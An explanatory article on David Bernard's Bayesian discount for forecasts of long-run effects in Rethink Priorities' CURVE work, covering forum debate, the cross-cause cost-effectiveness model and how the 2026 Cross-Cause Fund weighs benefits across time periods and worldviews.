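The formula also seems unlikely to apply to benefits on that scale. Bernard measured effects on outcomes such as income and health in standard deviations, and an effect on a person's income will not grow a billionfold. Growth that large would have to come from a larger population, so the main uncertainty would be the population's future size, and none of the eight trials contains evidence about that.

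### What to believe before seeing the estimate

Bernard kept the prior variance constant for simplicity, although he thought it probably rises with the time horizon. A person who knows nothing about an intervention may be unsure of its effect next year and even less sure of its effect in a century. The weight a prediction deserves depends on the prior variance relative to the noise, so if both grow in proportion, the weight stays the same at every horizon.

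In a comment on the Rethink Priorities report, Vasco Grilo wrote that his actions could have a much greater effect in 10 years than in 10 million. He therefore expected the prior variance to fall over time, which makes the discount on distant predictions heavier. If the variance had fallen to a tenth of its starting value by year 540, a prediction for that year would get a weight of about 1% instead of 10%.

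On 30 November 2023, Bernard commented on *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Jack Malde's review of the whole series (JKM 2023). He said that, intuitively, the prior variance grows as fast as the variance of the signal, so the signal would not be discounted at all.

If the prior variance grows in proportion to the noise variance, the weight stays constant, but not at 100%. If the prior variance starts at 0.054 and both variances rise by 0.0009 a year, the weight falls from 100% towards 50%. If the prior variance rises only a tenth as fast as the noise variance, the weight never drops below about 9%, whereas under Bernard's constant prior variance it falls to about 0.006% after a million years.

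Bernard agreed that more work on the prior would be valuable but wasn't sure that it was a crucial consideration. He added that the ability to predict long-run effects had been an important crux for him, and that it seemed to matter more to people who lean towards helping the present generation than to longtermists. But for the distant future, Grilo's question matters more than the exact slope of the noise. Tripling the slope cuts the weight to about a third, while a slowly rising prior variance can keep the weight from approaching zero. The trials can't settle Grilo's question, because it concerns what effects are possible over thousands of years.

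The shape of the prior matters too. Real effects often have fat tails, with extreme values much more common than in a bell curve. Bernard says the consequences of fat tails depend on the exact distributions and on whether extreme harm is as likely as extreme benefit. Grilo suggested applying the results to the logarithm of the benefit, and Bernard accepted the point. This works for quantities that are always positive, but not for interventions that might backfire, because negative effects have no logarithm.

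Bernard notes that a prior about AI may have two peaks, because some people expect AI to go either very well or very badly. Suppose the only possibilities are +1 and −1, equally likely, and the signal is 1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the posterior estimate is 0.76, compared with 0.5 under a bell curve with the same prior variance. If the noise has a variance of 10, the two estimates are 0.10 and 0.09. In this simple case, the prior's shape hardly matters when the evidence is poor, as it is for most forecasts of the far future.

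### From aid trials to existential risk

Researchers don't choose at random which trials to follow for a decade. Bernard thinks they may prefer trials with large early effects and good prospects of lasting ones. The results of those trials could be easier to predict, in which case his estimate of the slope would be too low.

Malde doubted how far results from development trials apply to other interventions, and Bernard lists the same limitation. Researchers can measure a cash grant's effects in a survey and learn from hundreds of similar grants, but they can do neither for work to prevent an AI catastrophe. This suggests that forecasts of that work's effects are noisier from the start, though it isn't evidence of how quickly the noise grows.

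Correcting for bias is also harder. Bernard could correct for it because he knew the true results, but nobody has a set of averted extinctions to check forecasts against. The direction of the bias may also depend on the method. The surrogate index gave estimates that were too low, but in *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found across 100 projects that human forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average.

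Some outside evidence supports a steady rise in noise over a few decades. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested models on annual data from many countries. For variables that don't return to a stable level, a random walk gave reasonably accurate ranges. In a random walk, each year adds an independent shock, so the variance of the forecast error grows by the same amount each year. For variables that tend to return to a stable level, an AR(1) was one of two models that did well. In an AR(1), shocks gradually die out and uncertainty eventually levels off. If noise levelled off in Bernard's formula, so would the weight. However, these forecasts concern the state of an economy, not the effect of an action on it.

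Records of older predictions are less helpful. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at forecasts made at least 10 years ahead and found that many were too vague to score.

A weight of 10% in year 561 means that the forecaster had little ability to foresee the benefit in that year, not that nine-tenths of it has faded by then. The model treats each year's signal separately, although the years after a prevented extinction are closely linked. A forecaster who is confident that a project will save humanity in year 10 still needs to predict later survival, but doesn't need a new estimate of the project's effect for every century.

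Bernard also suggests giving less weight to estimates that already contain the modeller's prior, such as those from Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, to avoid counting the prior twice. But an estimate can need more weight instead if the modeller has already lowered it because large effects are rare. Applying the full discount would then lower it twice for the same reason.

### People as forecasters

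Most claims about existential risk rest on human judgement rather than on a formula like the surrogate index. Bernard studied human forecasts for his thesis. In a funding proposal on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, he wrote that most research tests predictions of what the world will be like, whereas people trying to improve it need to predict what difference an action will make.

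He asked participants to predict the 5-to-10-year results of seven trials, showing them only the early results, typically from year 2. The long-run results were due within months, so he could soon score what was in effect an eight-year forecast.

In his report on the project to Manifund, Bernard said that experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. The forecasters beat the academics when he scored the full range of outcomes each person considered possible, but not when he scored only their central guesses. They were better at judging how unsure to be, although all three groups were overconfident. He recruited fewer than the 30 forecasters he had hoped for, partly because $50 an hour was too little for many of them.

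A fuller analysis, with 511 participants and 25,980 forecasts, was less encouraging. Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks, and advice on forecasting or details of the trial didn't make people more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt did find that the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. But people who were more confident tended to be less accurate.

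These results make it harder to defend relying heavily on any one expert's estimate of a project's effects. In Webb's model, an overconfident person underestimates the noise in a signal and so gives it too much weight. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, the signal should get a weight of 50%, but someone who thinks the noise variance is a quarter of its true size will give it 80%.

Bernard later returned to the subject with the economist Eva Vivalt in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of the book *Essays on Longtermism*. One response, *When decay meets stakes*, argues that long-term priorities can remain rational even as forecasting skill declines, if three conditions all hold: the stakes grow with the horizon or stay fat-tailed, people invest in research and error correction that slow the decline, and they choose interventions that would still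 work if the forecaster's model were wrong. The first condition, like the sums above, depends on how growth compares with noise. In those sums, cubic growth outpaces the noise, while a constant benefit gains very little from lasting longer.

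## Reception on the EA Forum and the treatment of long-run effects in later models

The question of whether value grows faster than foresight declines came up again when Rethink Priorities built software to compare causes directly.

### The 2023 cross-cause model

The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good $1,000 does in global health, animal welfare or existential risk work. It converts every benefit into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Users enter a range for each input. According to Rethink Priorities, the program then draws random values and calculates a result 150,000 times. Each run also randomly determines whether the project works. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of the runs record no benefit, so a cautious donor can see how often the money would achieve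 nothing.

An existential risk project in the model lowers the risk for a few decades, or accidentally raises it, and has no effect on risk after that. By default, the model counts only the first 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users can extend this period, in which case humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time.

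Vasco Grilo posted the results he got from the default settings. The existential risk figures changed from run to run, so he vouched only for their order of magnitude.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Direct cash transfers | 2 |
| Health work that just meets GiveWell's funding bar | 21 |
| Cage-free campaign for hens | 714 |
| Small project on AI misalignment | 1,718 |
| Small biosecurity project | 8,915 |
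| Small project on AI misuse | 269,000 |

The cost-effectiveness estimates for the two AI projects differ by a factor of about 160, which is more than the gap between the misalignment project and GiveWell's bar. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview, told Grilo to put very little trust in the model's defaults. The team had wanted them to reflect the best evidence but couldn't agree on the values.

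When users allow a long future, existential risk work has the highest expected value under settings the team finds plausible. But the average of 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and it settles only after billions of runs. Dan Keys, a commenter, suggested that this happens because a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction will do so in only one or two of the 150,000 runs. A single run in which the project backfires and stops humanity from spreading quickly through space can then make the average negative. Keys proposed calculating the chance of averting extinction separately from the value of averting it, which should give a steadier average with fewer runs. The need for billions of runs therefore comes partly from the computing method and doesn't show that the expected value is unknowable.

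Bernard treats an estimate like this as a noisy signal and combines it with a prior, but it isn't obvious how noisy the signal is. The right measure is how far the estimated average might be from the true one, not the spread of the simulated results. A project with a known 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion lives has extremely variable results, yet its expected value is exactly 10,000 lives.

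Running the model more times reduces only the sampling error. The team may also have chosen the wrong inputs or connected them wrongly, and Rethink Priorities warns that its results would then span too narrow a range. For instance, the program draws each input independently, but if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative. Suppose the prior variance and the known noise variance are both 1. The estimate seems to deserve a weight of 50%, but if model error adds another 2 to the noise variance, the right weight is 25%. Bernard's warning against counting a prior twice also applies, because the ranges users enter already reflect what they find plausible.

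Bernard's part in the model was small. The acknowledgements credit him and four colleagues with "conceptual guidance". He isn't among the eight people who Rethink Priorities says designed and wrote the model, a group that includes Shiller, Laura Duffy and Peter Wildeford.

### What readers made of the sequence

The forum post introducing the model drew 95 comments. One reader thought a 1,000-year horizon was far too short for someone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for a common-sense case based on the next few generations. The team replied that its members had disagreed and had chosen 1,000 years as a compromise.

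Zach Stein-Perlman worried that the tool would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because its defaults leave out technologies such as probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. Grilo answered that if the population stays around 10 billion and people live for about 100 years, a future with 10⁷⁰ lives requires an existential risk of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. Stein-Perlman expected a much larger population, and he was highly confident that risk would be practically zero once civilization had stabilized, which was the claim Bernard had found most fragile. He also accepted that the true ratio between causes is far below 10²⁰, mainly because health and animal work also has long-run effects, which the model leaves out.

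After reading the whole sequence, Jack Malde, writing as JKM, still preferred to maximize expected value. But he had become less certain that this puts existential risk first, because the enormous values depend on contentious conditions such as rapid growth and a time of perils. Besides doubting the trial data, he thought the sequence had treated existential risk work too much as a single thing. He asked whether some projects have effects that both last and wouldn't have happened anyway.

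Malde argued that extinction is permanent but survival isn't, since humanity could escape one disaster and die in the next. He suggested that a project that moves the world from one lasting state to another would avoid this problem. His examples were influencing which country first develops AI powerful enough to lock in its values, and raising concern for digital minds before they become numerous. He acknowledged that a better locked-in state might be worth little if humanity went extinct anyway. His suggestion addresses the risk that later events will cancel a project's effects more than the difficulty of predicting those effects, because a donor would still have to foresee which state would be better and whether a grant would help bring it about.

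Grilo and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about both problems in the comments on the cross-cause model. Greenblatt guessed that a global dictatorship would have about a 5% chance of lasting more than 10 billion years, given what AI might make possible. Grilo's guess was closer to one in a million. He added that the probability hardly mattered to him, since he couldn't say which form of government would be better so far in the future.

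Malde said he would keep pointing people towards existential risk work, "albeit with a bit more trepidation". He thought much of the criticism would be moot if fanaticism proved acceptable.

One commenter on Rethink Priorities' introductory post argued that maximizing an expected value leads to fanaticism only when value has no upper limit. Someone could instead maximize a function that always rises with total welfare but never exceeds a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 and the status quo counts as 0, a one-in-a-million chance of any benefit, however large, is worth at most a millionth. This person would still rank outcomes that are sure to happen exactly as someone who adds up welfare does. The team replied that it had focused on the approach of ignoring very small probabilities because it thought people probably do that in practice.

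Another reader thought the sequence addressed the wrong disagreement. In their experience, most people with carefully considered reasons for favouring global health don't reject maximizing expected value, but distrust simple expected value calculations as a way of achieving it and use other tools to decide. The reader thought the sequence neglected this question, except possibly in the planned work on uncertainty over time, which became Bernard's report. The team replied that it was only a few months old and agreed that it had no general theory of how to decide under uncertainty.

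A third exchange concerned cluelessness, the worry that nobody can tell whether an action's effects are good or bad overall. One commenter was reluctant to fund global health because people whose lives are saved may eat more animals, but had no similar concern about AI safety research. The reply was that cluelessness comes in degrees and affects every cause. AI safety, for example, seems to have inspired people to found companies that now race to build more powerful AI. The commenter thought such companies would have appeared anyway. Bob Fischer's team hoped to study the problem later.

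### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities later had to turn these judgements into grants when it launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026 (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The fund divides donations among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model combines 14 "worldviews", each with its own assumptions about animals, risk and the future. Each worldview has a credence, which is a probability-like weight.

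The model estimates every fund's benefits in six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. At launch, each worldview had a time discount between 0 and 1 for each period. The model multiplied the benefits by these discounts and by the worldview's moral weights, then added up the results.

The Donor Compass lets people run the fund's model with their own assumptions. The first example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* is a worldview that counts only humans, is neutral about risk and gives benefits after 500 years a discount factor of 0.10. Under this worldview, GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000, while Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological catastrophes, scores about 10³¹ and gets the whole $10 million. The discount factor for benefits after 500 years would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for the two funds to score the same. Bernard's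 discount wouldn't change the ranking, because his formula still gives a weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to a prediction for a billion years from now.

Changing the attitude to risk does reverse the result. An "upside skeptical" worldview gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly less, and none above the 99.9th. GiveWell's score barely changes, while Sentinel Bio's falls to about −5 × 10²⁹, so GiveWell gets all the money. Sentinel Bio's expected loss is so large because far-future effects still count, but the adjustment removes the rare successes and keeps the rare cases of harm.

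The method of combining worldviews matters as much. Suppose the skeptical worldview gets 80% credence and the neutral one 20%. If each controls a matching share of the budget, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. But if the model averages their scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because 20% of 10³¹ is still far larger than any score for GiveWell. Malde favours this kind of averaging, so his argument needed existential risk work to be hugely valuable under his preferred theory, but not under the others.

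In the fund's launch settings, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything beyond 100 years. A reader asked whether giving the last period any weight above zero would strongly affect the model's results. The team agreed in Rethink Priorities' comment section that it could, but said the mixture of worldviews limited the effect.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* makes the stronger claim that even a small amount of risk aversion or cluelessness favours a more diversified portfolio. The worked example doesn't support this for cluelessness, because cutting the value of the far future by 90%, or even 99.99%, leaves Sentinel Bio far ahead. Cluelessness leads to diversification when part of the budget is assigned to worldviews that ignore the far future entirely.

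Many other inputs are also judgement calls. At launch, the model reduced the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40%, to account for the possibility that AI would make that work pointless. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, chose the figure himself after informally asking several people. He said that raising it to 90% would move little extra money to AI. Another reader, Nick Laing, worried that a team with strong ties to animal welfare and catastrophic risk might be biased in making such choices. Davis replied that every organization in effective altruism, including his own, was biased on this question, and that Rethink Priorities published its assumptions for that reason.

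### Wash-out and cluelessness factors

The launch announcement described a single time discount for each period, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes two factors. The wash-out factor allows for benefits that fade, or for a future smaller than the model assumes. The cluelessness factor allows for worldviews under which effects don't count if any guess about whether they do more good than harm would be arbitrary. Each factor ranges from 0, which excludes a period, to 1, which counts it in full.

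A law protecting hens might be repealed after 20 years, which is a reason to give it a low wash-out factor in later periods. A grant that changes which country leads in AI might matter for thousands of years, but nobody might be able to tell whether the change is for the better. Under a given worldview, the grant could then have a wash-out factor near 1 and a cluelessness factor of 0. Grilo raised both issues in his two replies to Greenblatt, doubting that a dictatorship would last and that he could judge it if it did.

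The default factors differ between worldviews, and Rethink Priorities lists them in a separate table of inputs. The table below compares the average weights implied by Bernard's central estimate with the single time discounts from the Donor Compass example. Those discounts are illustrative and are not the fund's defaults.

| Years from now | Average weight from Bernard's estimate | Time discount in the example |
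|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5–10 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10–20 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20–100 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 100–500 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Over 500 | Under 0.11 | 0.10 |

The columns have similar values for the first 20 years, but they measure different things. Bernard's weight is how far to trust a forecast over a prior centred on zero. The time discount is how much a benefit in that period counts under a worldview, for whatever reason. Wash-out is about how much of the effect will remain, even if the forecaster has perfect foresight. Cluelessness is closest to Bernard's idea, since under his prior an extremely noisy signal also gives an estimate near zero. But his weight shrinks gradually and never reaches zero, and he calculated it from forecast errors, whereas the worldview factors are judgements.

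Using a single factor for everything after 500 years is also very coarse. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* treats this period as 2,000 years long when it converts totals to yearly figures, although the period has no end. Bernard's weight would average about 0.05 over those 2,000 years, but about 0.0004 if the period ran to year one million.

Duffy raised this difficulty in the comments on the fund's launch. She thought a future version might apply a Bayesian discount of the kind Bernard had discussed to each year's benefits, and that year 501 should get a different discount from year one million. Bernard's formula gives these years weights of about 0.11 and 0.00006. She also noted that the launch model largely assumed a time of perils, partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because people working on catastrophic risks commonly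 believe in one. Bernard had given the AI version of this view low credence. Duffy wanted later versions to include other possibilities, such as constant risk or repeated dangerous periods. The wash-out factor can roughly reflect the same doubt in a worldview, since it covers the chance that the future is smaller than assumed.

In its launch announcement, Rethink Priorities credits the CURVE sequence as one of the projects behind the fund. Duffy's comment shows that the team saw Bernard's discount as a possible improvement. In the fund's published methodology, factors are set separately for each worldview and each period.
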